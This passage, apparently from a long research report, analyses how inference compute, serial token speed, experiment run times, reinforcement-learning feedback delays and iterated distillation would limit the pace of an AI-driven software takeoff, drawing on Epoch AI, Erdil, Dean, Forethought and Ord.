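| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

The same chips running the same model can support 40 times as many copies in the first row as in the last. Automated researchers would probably be nearer the last row, since they must keep track of code, results and earlier reasoning. That row may underestimate the number of copies, though, because Epoch treats each request as a single exchange, so the model reprocesses its whole context for every 1,000 tokens it writes. An agent that keeps its cache between steps would avoid much of that computation and depend more on memory. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a newer test, AgentX, that measures long coding sessions of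 this kind.

### Counting agents through 2027

An Epoch report from October 2026 estimates how many AI agents could run at once, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly 2 billion.

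Epoch AI introduced the report by saying that the buildout "could support more AI agents than the US has workers". About 160 million people work in the United States, so the claim holds for frontier models only at the very top of the range. The choice of model affects the estimate more than the uncertainty about chips does, since the upper bound for cheap models is about 12 times that for frontier models.

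Agents and workers aren't directly comparable either. An agent can run 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works, but it may need several attempts at a task that a person would finish in one.

These figures also cover all the world's chips, but a software-driven takeoff would happen inside a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If that share held, they could together run about 7 to 50 million frontier-model agents, divided between customers and research.

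AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a fast-takeoff scenario, is unusual in estimating both the number of copies and their speed. It projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would equal the thinking of 50 million people, if a few fast copies are worth as much as many slow ones.

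### How fast capacity is growing

In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the computing power of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4× a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1×. It expected the slower of these to set the long-run pace, so a model of fixed size could generate about 3.4 times as many tokens each year as the year before.

Epoch AI has since built an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. In November 2026, Epoch published the first result from combining the index with sales data. *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing power for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in inference, grew 2.6×.

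A takeoff model that projects the number of runnable copies from 8-bit compute alone would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 1.8 after one year, and by a factor of 3 after two if the difference persisted. It might not persist, because one year's growth could reflect a one-time switch to systems designed for inference. Growth in hardware capacity also excludes any gains from better models, which could be larger.

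The gap also makes the old rule less reliable, because model size cancels out of the formula only if the chips that trained a model are equally good at running it. A lab whose training chips are short of memory bandwidth may be able to run far fewer copies than an estimate based on FLOP would predict, particularly with long contexts.

### Whether heavy inference stays expensive

The population estimates describe a fixed model at one moment, and Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about what happens afterwards. Ord expects the cost of longer thinking to last because it recurs with every use. He has also examined how the cost of METR's tasks changed as models' time horizons grew.

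In its reply, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps regardless of the model. But all the models in Ord's comparison were among the best when they came out, so the comparison can't show what the same capability costs a year later. Epoch estimated very roughly that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

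Epoch gave several reasons for the decline. Smaller models come to match older, larger ones, partly by learning from a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Operators find ways to serve each token with less computation, and newer chips do more for the same money. Models can also learn to use fewer tokens, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens than o4-mini on FrontierMath, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over eight months. That is a little over fivefold a year, near the bottom of Epoch's range.

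In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled a large dataset of benchmark running costs and also found that the price of a given score falls about 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. But they found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more expensive models, which is Ord's complaint.

Epoch published a fuller analysis in September 2026, described in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Epoch tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less (Tabarrok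 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

That example works out at about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices don't fall at a steady rate. The French article *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* reports that they fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, in Turkish, adds that the rate slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Over a year, those rates would cut prices about 75-fold and 5-fold. The pattern also varied by test, and on some tests prices stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly.

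Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token of matching a given benchmark score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. It later said this wasn't ideal evidence, because the price per token ignores how many tokens a reasoning model uses, and because the lowest prices may belong to models tuned to the benchmarks. The newer data avoid the first problem by measuring the price per answer, but they still depend on benchmarks, and distilled models tend to do better on those than on other work. Epoch also suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents, however well they are trained.

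The bigger problem for a takeoff model is that prices don't measure compute. A company that halves its profit margin cuts its price without getting any more work out of its chips. List prices can also understate how much the cost of a job has fallen. According to Live Trading News' *AI Development* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September at a price per token 20% lower than before, but said that a typical job would cost about 40% less. To estimate how many copies a fixed stock of chips can run, a modeller needs to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from software, and nobody has done that with these data.

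### The compute crunch

The price of old capabilities can fall while the best ones are in short supply. Epoch's May analysis found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as chips' capacity to produce tokens at a fixed model size.

It also estimated the demand from coding alone. About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's staff, at about 1 million output tokens each per day, they would need about 200 million tokens per second. If they all used as much as Apple reportedly allows some engineers, up to 25 million tokens each per day, they would need about 4 billion per second. The chips in the earlier table could supply 6 billion tokens per second at a context of 25,000 tokens. At those growth rates, the high estimate of demand would overtake supply within about five months, and the low one in a little over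 three years.

Epoch stresses that these comparisons are rough, because nobody outside the companies knows which models people use, and better software lets people switch to smaller ones. It expects everyday users to switch, while the largest models get more expensive and are used for the work that pays most, such as coding. Anthropic had already cut usage limits at peak hours. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised its hourly price for an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, although older chips normally get cheaper.

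How much Ord's point matters for takeoff therefore depends on timing. Suppose the first AI that can do a researcher's job needs 100 times as much inference as a model that simply answers. If the cost of inference fell 13-fold a year, the fall would offset that extra cost in about 22 months. A fivefold annual fall would take almost three years, and the 66% quarterly fall seen for newly reached scores would take about 13 months. The first automated researchers would be scarce only at the start of a takeoff as long as Davidson's median of 2.9 years, but they would be scarce throughout one lasting a few months, unless AI researchers also sped up the fall in cost.

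Scarcity also matters less if the AI is cheaper than the person it replaces. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. With 100 times as much inference, the AI would cost $100 to $1,000, so it would be worth running only if it were better or faster than a person. If prices then fell 13-fold in a year, the same work would cost about $8 to $77.

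## How long chains of thought limit the speed of automated research

Cheaper inference lets a lab run more copies of a model, but it doesn't make any one copy finish sooner. A model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so two copies can't write different parts of the same chain at once. The time a chain takes is its length divided by the copy's serial speed, the number of tokens it writes per second. A million-token chain takes 2.8 hours at 100 tokens per second and 17 minutes at 1,000.

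In Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would need between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours, so it could be more than three times as fast as the person or take almost three times as long. A lab with a million copies could do a million of these tasks at once, but if each task depends on the result of the one before, a million copies would take as long as one.

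### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest evenly, then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a research project takes 10 million tokens, of which one million must be generated in sequence and the other nine million can be divided perfectly among parallel copies of the model.

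| Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Time to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 28 hours | 1× |
| 10 | 100 | 5.3 hours | 5.3× |
| 100 | 100 | 3 hours | 9.2× |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.8 hours | 9.9× |
| 10 | 1,000 | 32 minutes | 53× |

With 100 copies, the single chain takes up 92% of the remaining time, so adding more copies barely helps. Ten copies that each run ten times as fast generate as many tokens per second as the 100 copies, but finish the work almost six times as fast.

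### What sets serial speed

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how fast a provider can serve a model and how much extra speed costs. In his simplest version, the time per token is:

time per token = time for chips to communicate + the longer of (time to read from memory, time for arithmetic)

Users who share a chip share each reading of the model's parameters, as in the Kimi example. On an H100, reading takes as long as the arithmetic when about 300 users share the chip. Up to that point, adding users reduces the chip time per token without slowing anyone down.

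To go faster, a provider can spread the model over several chips, so that each one reads only part of it. Llama 3 70B's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision. A single H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read them, which limits it to 24 tokens per second. Spreading the model over 26 chips cuts the reading time to 1.6 milliseconds, but the chips then have to exchange results four times in each of the model's 80 layers, which adds 2.6 milliseconds. The speed rises to about 234 tokens per second, the maximum in this version of the calculation. With 100 chips, the extra communication would lower it to about 160.

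If communication were instant, eight times as many chips would give four times the speed at only twice the cost per token, and a provider could repeat this indefinitely. Erdil argues that communication delays prevent providers from doing this. The delays also limit the gains from faster memory, so doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 20%. Chips from Groq, which specializes in fast inference, have up to 80 TB per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as Nvidia's H100. Yet in 2024 Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using Nvidia chips.

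Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, gives a bigger improvement. In Erdil's calculations, it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at about 12% higher cost per token. The speedup is also limited, because if the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, each check yields at most five tokens on average, however many the small model drafts.

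His full model, which includes speculative decoding, gives the following speeds for H100s rented at $2 an hour. The row for GPT-4 uses an outside guess at its design.

| Model | Highest speed (tokens per second) | Speed a provider would choose | Cost per million tokens at the chosen speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 |
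| GPT-4 | 106 | 61 | $4.53 |

Faster service costs more because fewer users share each chip and the chips spend more of their time waiting. To explain the prices and speeds he saw in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers valued a token about eight times as much if it arrived twice as fast. The chosen speeds in the table depend on a similarly strong preference for speed.

Bigger models are also slower. As a rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with 100 times as many parameters runs about a tenth as fast. Long contexts slow models down further. With a context of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, reads 36 GB of stored context for every token it writes. When it serves more than seven users at once, reading their contexts takes longer than reading the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 stores its context in about a sixth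 of the space. A long chain of thought can therefore slow down as it grows, unless the model summarizes its earlier work and discards the details.

On past trends, new hardware increases the number of AI copies that can run far more than the speed of each copy. Erdil finds that over three generations of Nvidia chips up to the H100, serial speed at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25% per generation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a single year. Newer systems may improve speed more than the older trend suggests, because a GB200 rack closely connects 72 chips, while Erdil assumed groups of eight.

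### The choice between copies and speed

Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027, worked out how a lab could use a fixed set of chips to run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. He imagined 1,000 specialized 2027 inference chips, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The first and last rows of this table are his two extremes, and the middle row applies his assumptions to a case in between.

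| Setup | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second | Time for a million-token chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on 1 chip, shared by 440 copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million | 6.2 hours |
| Model spread over 10 chips, shared by 200 copies | 20,000 | 720 | 14 million | 23 minutes |
| Model spread over 10 chips, shared by 10 copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million | 12 minutes |

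Each copy in the last row is 30 times as fast as in the first, but total output is one-fifteenth as large. The middle row looks like a good compromise, with copies 16 times as fast as in the first row and total output only about a quarter lower.

Dean's result looks so good because he assumed that the ten chips could communicate without delay. His model has 250 layers, so four exchanges per layer, as in Erdil's calculation, would mean 1,000 exchanges for each token. At 1,350 tokens per second, each exchange would have to finish in less than a millionth of a second. Erdil estimates that an H100 takes about 11 millionths of a second to start one calculation and the exchange that follows it. Those delays alone would limit Dean's model to about 90 tokens per second before speculative decoding.

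Dean acknowledged that he hadn't fully modeled communication between chips, but thought it unlikely to change his curves much. Judging by Erdil's figures, it could change them a great deal unless 2027 chips communicate much faster. If AI that can replace a lab's whole research staff arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expected in November 2026, it will probably run at first on chips that labs already own or have ordered.

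Keeping the whole model on one very large chip would avoid most of these delays. The WSE-3, which Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer, has nearly 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but only 44 GB of memory. Dean's model takes up 5 TB at 4-bit precision, so it would need about 114 of these chips, costing $230 million to $340 million at his prices. Those chips would still have to communicate with each other, so this hardware suits small models better.

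Dean guessed that a lab would value copies and speed about equally. He forecast 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second at the end of the year, by which time he expected the best model to have shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. He described the fastest of these systems as thinking at many times human speed, but their speed advantage in finishing tasks would be smaller if they used as many tokens per task as GPT-5 does. At 430 tokens per second, they would take between 4 and 39 minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour, which is 1.5 to 15 times as fast.

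### What an extra copy is worth

Takeoff models usually represent the limits on parallel work with an exponent. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) raises the number of parallel researchers to the power 0.6, so doubling their number increases useful labor by about 50%. It then raises labor to the power 0.5, because experiment compute also limits progress. Speeding up the researchers' thinking escapes the first penalty but not the second:

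pace of software progress ∝ (number of researchers)^0.3 × (thinking speed)^0.5

Suppose AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable ones that each think 30 times as fast. The extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, so together they make it about 15 times as fast. If the lab used the same 900-fold increase in labor entirely for copies, progress would be about 8 times as fast, compared with 30 times as fast if it could use all of it for speed.

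By this formula, making each copy twice as fast on a fixed set of chips speeds up research as long as the cost per token rises by less than about 60%. Compared with the setup that runs the most copies in Dean's example, the middle setup would produce research about 1.6 times as fast, and the setup with the fastest copies would produce it about 12% more slowly. Under the formula, speed is worth much less to research than to the customers in Erdil's calculation, who would pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast.

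Forethought's exponent of 0.6 is an assumption, and it may be too generous for very large numbers of copies. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from adding a few more workers depends on how much of the remaining time they can divide between them. An exponent of 0.6 means that 60% of the remaining time is divisible. That share should fall towards zero as copies multiply, but Forethought keeps the exponent fixed. In its model, a million copies would do the work of about 4,000, whereas a project with even 1% of its work in sequence could speed up at most 100-fold.

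*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, May 2025) used a steeper penalty for large workforces. It compared three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 employees, all as good as the best in the field, and 50 years to work. It represents a lab whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

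Greenblatt, the main author, guessed that NormalCorp would make progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. If so, he argued, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess was about 20 times. Anyone who thinks a lab would lose a lot from having slower and fewer people, but gain little from having faster and more numerous ones, has to explain why today's labs happen to be at the point where the gains run out.

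One possible explanation is that coordination gets harder as a workforce grows, which is why AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many employees as NormalCorp but SlowCorp is only five times smaller. The comparison uses an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 from there to 200,000. Another is that people lose much of a single week to getting started, so SlowCorp may look worse than it should. Labs have also adapted to their current mix of researchers and chips, so any large change in the mix could hurt. Greenblatt replied that the field has already adapted to more than 10 million times as much compute as it had in 2012. Forethought's analysis weakens that reply a little, because the largest experiments have grown along with the compute, and labs can't run many more of them than before.

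Forethought's formula gives AutomatedCorp a speedup of about 23 from the number of copies and their speed alone, close to Greenblatt's 20. The match only mildly supports these estimates because both depend on judgment about the same kind of question. Replacing the 0.6 exponent in Forethought's formula with Greenblatt and Lifland's 0.3 for large workforces would make speed so much more valuable that a lab would gain from doubling each copy's speed even if that made tokens five times as expensive.

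Over time, labs may increase the number of AI copies much more than their speed, although speed is more valuable. Forethought cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each much more capable but thinking only four times as fast. By Forethought's exponents, the extra copies and speed would together make research about 16 times as fast, before counting the added capability.

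### Waiting for experiments

Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. The slow-corporations comparison deliberately leaves this out by ignoring the fact that a company with 50 years could run a five-year training job. A real lab would have only one calendar year, however fast its AIs thought. To researchers working at 50 times human speed, a one-month training run would feel like a wait of more than four years.

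*Pseudocode for the model*, a working draft of a takeoff simulation, divides each simulated experiment into five parts: designing the experiment, designing the software, programming it, running it and analyzing the results. As AI improves, every part speeds up except running the experiment, although better monitoring can shorten the run, presumably by catching failures early. A research team does its thinking one task at a time but can run up to three experiments at once.

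Suppose an experiment takes three weeks to design and program, one week to run and one week to analyze. Researchers who work 50 times as fast would cut the total from five weeks to 1.08, a speedup of 4.6. Even infinitely fast researchers would achieve a speedup of only 5, because the run would still take a week. The team can do other work while it waits, so it may complete many more experiments per year, but a series of experiments that each build on the last can't take less time than its runs.

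Labs can shorten training runs with more efficient algorithms and more chips. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that AutomatedCorp's better algorithms would let it train a model of roughly GPT-4's ability with about 15,000 H100-hours, which is about a week on 100 chips. If the job split perfectly over 10,000 chips, it would take an hour and a half. Small experiments could become very quick. The largest ones are harder to shorten because they already use as many chips as the lab can connect, and smaller experiments can't always replace them because some findings only show up at full scale.

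Forethought models the same problem for training new models from scratch. If software improves ten times as fast, a lab that still trains each model for three months would be using badly outdated methods by the end of a run. In one version of Forethought's simulation, the lab therefore uses part of its software progress to shorten training runs instead of making the next model more capable. This did not change Forethought's main conclusion that AI would probably fit more than three years of progress into one.

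### Slow feedback from long tasks

Reinforcement learning adds another wait, because a lab can't grade an attempt and learn from it until the model has finished it. DeepSeek's R1 went through about 8,000 training steps, and by the end its attempts averaged about 9,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of that length takes a minute and a half, so 8,000 rounds, one after another, would take about eight days. If the attempts were 300,000 tokens long, as some of Cursor's now are, the same number of rounds would take nine months. At a million tokens, it would take two and a half years.

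These figures exclude the time spent updating the model and running any programs it uses during an attempt. If an AI researcher learns by running hour-long experiments, each experiment adds an hour to the attempt. Running more attempts in parallel gives the lab more data for each update but does not shorten the attempts.

Many labs could reduce the delay by training asynchronously. In ordinary RL, all the chips wait for the slowest attempt to finish before updating the model. In asynchronous RL, some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model using the finished ones, then send the new version to the chips generating attempts. This keeps the chips busy and allows far more updates per day.

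The updates then rely on older information. If the lab updates the model every five minutes and an attempt takes 2.8 hours, the model has changed about 33 times by the time the attempt ends. The training procedure can correct for this by giving less weight to attempts that the current model would be unlikely to make, but the correction gets less reliable as the versions drift apart, and it can't remove the delay. At 100 tokens per second, a lab has time in 90 days for about 780 attempts of a million tokens each, run one after another. The model can therefore build on its own earlier lessons at most about 780 times, however many updates the lab makes.

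A lab could shorten this loop by grading parts of an attempt, if it could tell early whether the work was going well. With Cursor's hints at the point of a mistake, a lab gets more information from each attempt, but only after the attempt has finished. A lab could also start attempts partway through a task, from saved copies of earlier work, so the model practices the later steps without repeating the earlier ones. That would work better for programming, where files record the state of the work, than for research that depends on a long line of thought.

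### Can parallel agents make up for it?

Running many agents at once saves the most time when they can work independently. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in a million-token attempt. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would need ten attempts on average, or 28 hours. If 22 copies try at the same time, there is a 90% chance that at least one succeeds within 2.8 hours. Villalobos and Atkinson found that repeated attempts at programming problems could replace a good deal of training compute, and all of those attempts can run in parallel.

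This method still takes at least as long as one attempt, and it has the same limits as any repeated sampling. Copies of the same model may also often have the same ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AIs doing research could each match the best humans and still do worse as a group than human researchers, because the AIs think too much alike. Their comparison assumes that labs have solved this problem.

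Agents can also divide a task. Suppose a lead agent writes a 100,000-token plan, ten helpers evenly split 800,000 tokens of work, and the lead then writes another 100,000 tokens to combine the results. The longest sequence is 280,000 tokens instead of a million, so the team finishes about 3.6 times as fast. With unlimited helpers, it could finish at most five times as fast. Each helper also has to read the plan, which adds to the total compute. AI teams might lose less to coordination than human teams do. Forethought speculates that future copies could exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages to each other.

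A third approach borrows the idea behind speculative decoding. While an experiment runs, agents could predict its result and start on the next one as if the prediction were correct. If they guess right 80% of the time, a chain of experiments could advance about five steps per wait, as in Erdil's calculation for drafted tokens. If they guess right 50% of the time, it could advance two. Research is most useful when nobody can predict the results, so this approach would probably speed up the most useful experiments least. Every wrong guess would also waste experiment compute.

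The evidence that parallel agents help is therefore good for tasks with automatic checks and much weaker for long research projects. Shortening the chains of thought may help more. At the same serial speed, GPT-5.2 would finish FrontierMath problems about nine times sooner than o4-mini because it used fewer tokens, a far bigger gain than Erdil found from a new generation of chips. But labs tend to use such improvements to attempt harder problems, which lengthens the chains again.

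Some tasks don't require a long chain of thought. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning made machine translation slightly worse, by just over one percentage point on a standard quality measure, while greatly increasing the cost of running the model. The cost gap grew with the length of the output, because memory bandwidth limited how fast the models could generate text. An automated research lab would have many routine tasks like this, and could reserve long chains of thought for the steps that other work depends on.

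## Distillation of reasoning traces as a feedback loop

Labs can also shorten a model's chains of thought by training it on its own long reasoning. In the cycle Ord proposed for using inference during training, the lab keeps the reasoning traces that reached good answers and distills them into the next model, which learns to reach the same answers with less thinking. When that model thinks at length, it starts from a higher level than its predecessor, and its best traces can train the model after it.

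A lab could keep improving its models for as long as it had chips and problems if every round adds as much as the one before, but the total gain levels off if each round adds less.

### How AlphaGo Zero repeated the cycle

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is still the clearest success. Ord describes its starting point, M₀, as a network with random settings that took a Go position and estimated which moves a good player would choose and who was likely to win. Two copies of M₀ then played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better play than the network could manage on its own. Training then adjusted the network so that its first guess came closer to the move the search had chosen, and its estimate of the winner came closer to the real result. The adjusted network, M₁, guided the search in the next round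 of games.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to zero. The full run lasted 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes. He calls the procedure iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the step that uses extra inference. Anthony and colleagues discovered it independently, as did Paul Christiano, who was working on AI safety.

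Ord's version for language models would start with something like GPT-4o as M₀. The lab would use RL to make it reason at length, then train M₁ to give answers of the same quality without the long reasoning. M₁ could be a new model or M₀ with more training. Ord says this could fail if the gains stop after a few rounds, if each round needs a bigger model or takes too long, or if the engineering takes years. The method might also work only in fields like mathematics and programming.

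The distillation cycle suits Go better than language because the rules of Go determine exactly who won each game, and search improves play from any starting network, even a random one.

### What distillation has done for language models

Most experiments with language models cover only the part of the loop where a smaller model learns from a stronger model's traces. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs.

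| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B (student) | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student matched its teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge. But the students needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less to reach the same MATH scores.

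Distillation also needs little data. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. At the earlier approximation of 2N FLOP per token, a teacher with a trillion parameters would use 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate them, about 0.01% of the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier pretraining example. If the lab kept only one trace in a hundred, generating the traces would still take about 1% of that pretraining compute.

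Academic groups have used the method too. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) cites s1, a small model built by Muennighoff and colleagues, as evidence that distillation can make compact models reason well. The paper also warns that student models tend to copy their teacher's long and unnecessary reasoning, which is a serious problem for the loop because the next model is supposed to think less than the last.

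According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B averages 17,556 tokens per answer with its thinking mode on and 3,719 with it off. If training could make the short answers as good as the long ones, the model would need about a fifth as many tokens.

*Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) attempts this directly with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees the problem and part of a finished reasoning trace, the student copy sees only the problem, and training makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's. The student's scores rose while its inference costs fell. It did better on unfamiliar problems from the same field than models that received ordinary fine-tuning, and it kept its abilities in other fields. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5, described earlier, work the same way in a commercial model, with the hinted model teaching the model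 without the hint. Reports suggest that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3.

The loop also requires the improved model to benefit further from thinking longer. *InftyThink+* (2026) tests this with a model that reasons in rounds and summarizes its work between them. Before RL, its scores on AIME problems stopped rising after a few rounds. After RL, they were higher at every number of rounds and kept rising for longer, though most of the gain still came in the first few rounds.

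### The loop as a series

The exchange rates between thinking and training give a rough value for one round:

gain from a round = β × OOMs of extra thinking × share of the gain that distillation keeps

With Ord's β of 0.7, thinking 100 times as long is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. If a round of distillation keeps 70% of that, it adds about 1 order of magnitude of effective compute, which the new model has without the extra thinking.

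Suppose each later round is worth q times the one before. If the first round adds g, then after n rounds:

total gain = g × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The total approaches g / (1 − q) when q is below 1 and grows without limit when q is 1 or more. The table shows the total in OOMs if the first round adds 1 OOM. A year would fit four rounds at three months each or twelve at one month each.

| Value of q | After 4 rounds | After 12 rounds | Limit |
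|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | none |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 21 | none |

Davidson's gap between 20% and full automation is four OOMs. The loop could cross it without bigger training runs or better algorithms only if q were above 0.75. Small differences in q matter most when q is near 1, since raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the total.

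In Go, q must have stayed very close to 1 for a long time. If q had been 0.7, AlphaGo Zero would have made more than 90% of its total gain in the first seven rounds, but it kept improving for weeks. Each round was also only 25,000 games, less than a thousandth of the full run.

The best published figures for language models come from a small experiment in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026). The experiment started with an ordinary fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and put it through four rounds of a distillation method. The model made fresh attempts in each round.

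| Stage | Score on MATH | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.5% | |
| Round 1 | 58.6% | +3.1 |
| Round 2 | 61.2% | +2.6 |
| Round 3 | 62.1% | +0.9 |
| Round 4 | 61.0% | −1.1 |

The second gain was 84% of the first, but the third was only 35% of the second, and the fourth round made the model slightly worse. No single q fits that pattern, and a lab that estimated q from its first two rounds would have been far too optimistic about the later ones. However, a 3-billion-parameter model may have much less room to improve than a frontier model, and differences of a point could be noise.

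### What sets the ratio

Checkable answers probably matter most. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. If a program can check the answer, the lab can sample 50 attempts, almost certainly get at least one correct trace, and train the student only on correct ones. The student might then solve the problem more often than its teacher did. Without a check, about nine in ten of the training traces would have a wrong answer.

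A larger model can gain more than a smaller one from revising its own work. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), extra passes over an answer raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 6 points and that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 1.3, with almost all of the gain in the first two or three passes. On tasks without checkable answers, where GPT-4.1 judged the results, the larger model still improved, but the smaller ones stayed level or got worse. Distillation can pass on the gains from longer thinking only if longer thinking improves the model's answers.

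Repeating the training loop doesn't seem to produce gains by itself. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own outputs and tracked personality traits, such as a tendency towards blissful language. With enough data, a trait could survive at least 20 cycles without getting stronger. Traits did grow in some runs, but unreliably. In one case, a trait grew when the researchers started it with 24 documents but almost vanished by the sixth cycle when they used 26. The study tracked traits rather than reasoning skills, but if mistakes behave the same way, an error that gets past the checks could last for many generations.

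A distillation loop can also make a model narrower. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which Epoch describes as distilled, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Gains on checkable problems may not carry over to other work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that even an AI with unlimited effective compute might stop improving at work that can't be scored automatically. Forethought, by contrast, looked for data shortages that would stop AI progress from accelerating and doubted that any would.

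The teacher also limits how capable the student can become. In the loop, the teacher is the student's predecessor with more time to think, so this limit rises each round. But a network of fixed size can learn only so much. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. After more than a thousand rounds of learning from search, AlphaGo Zero's final network still played far better with search than without it. To keep q high, a lab would probably have to pretrain a larger model from time to time.

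### Catching up and moving the frontier

A lab that distills another lab's stronger model can catch up but not pull ahead. Epoch asked whether distillation would be enough for labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute to catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

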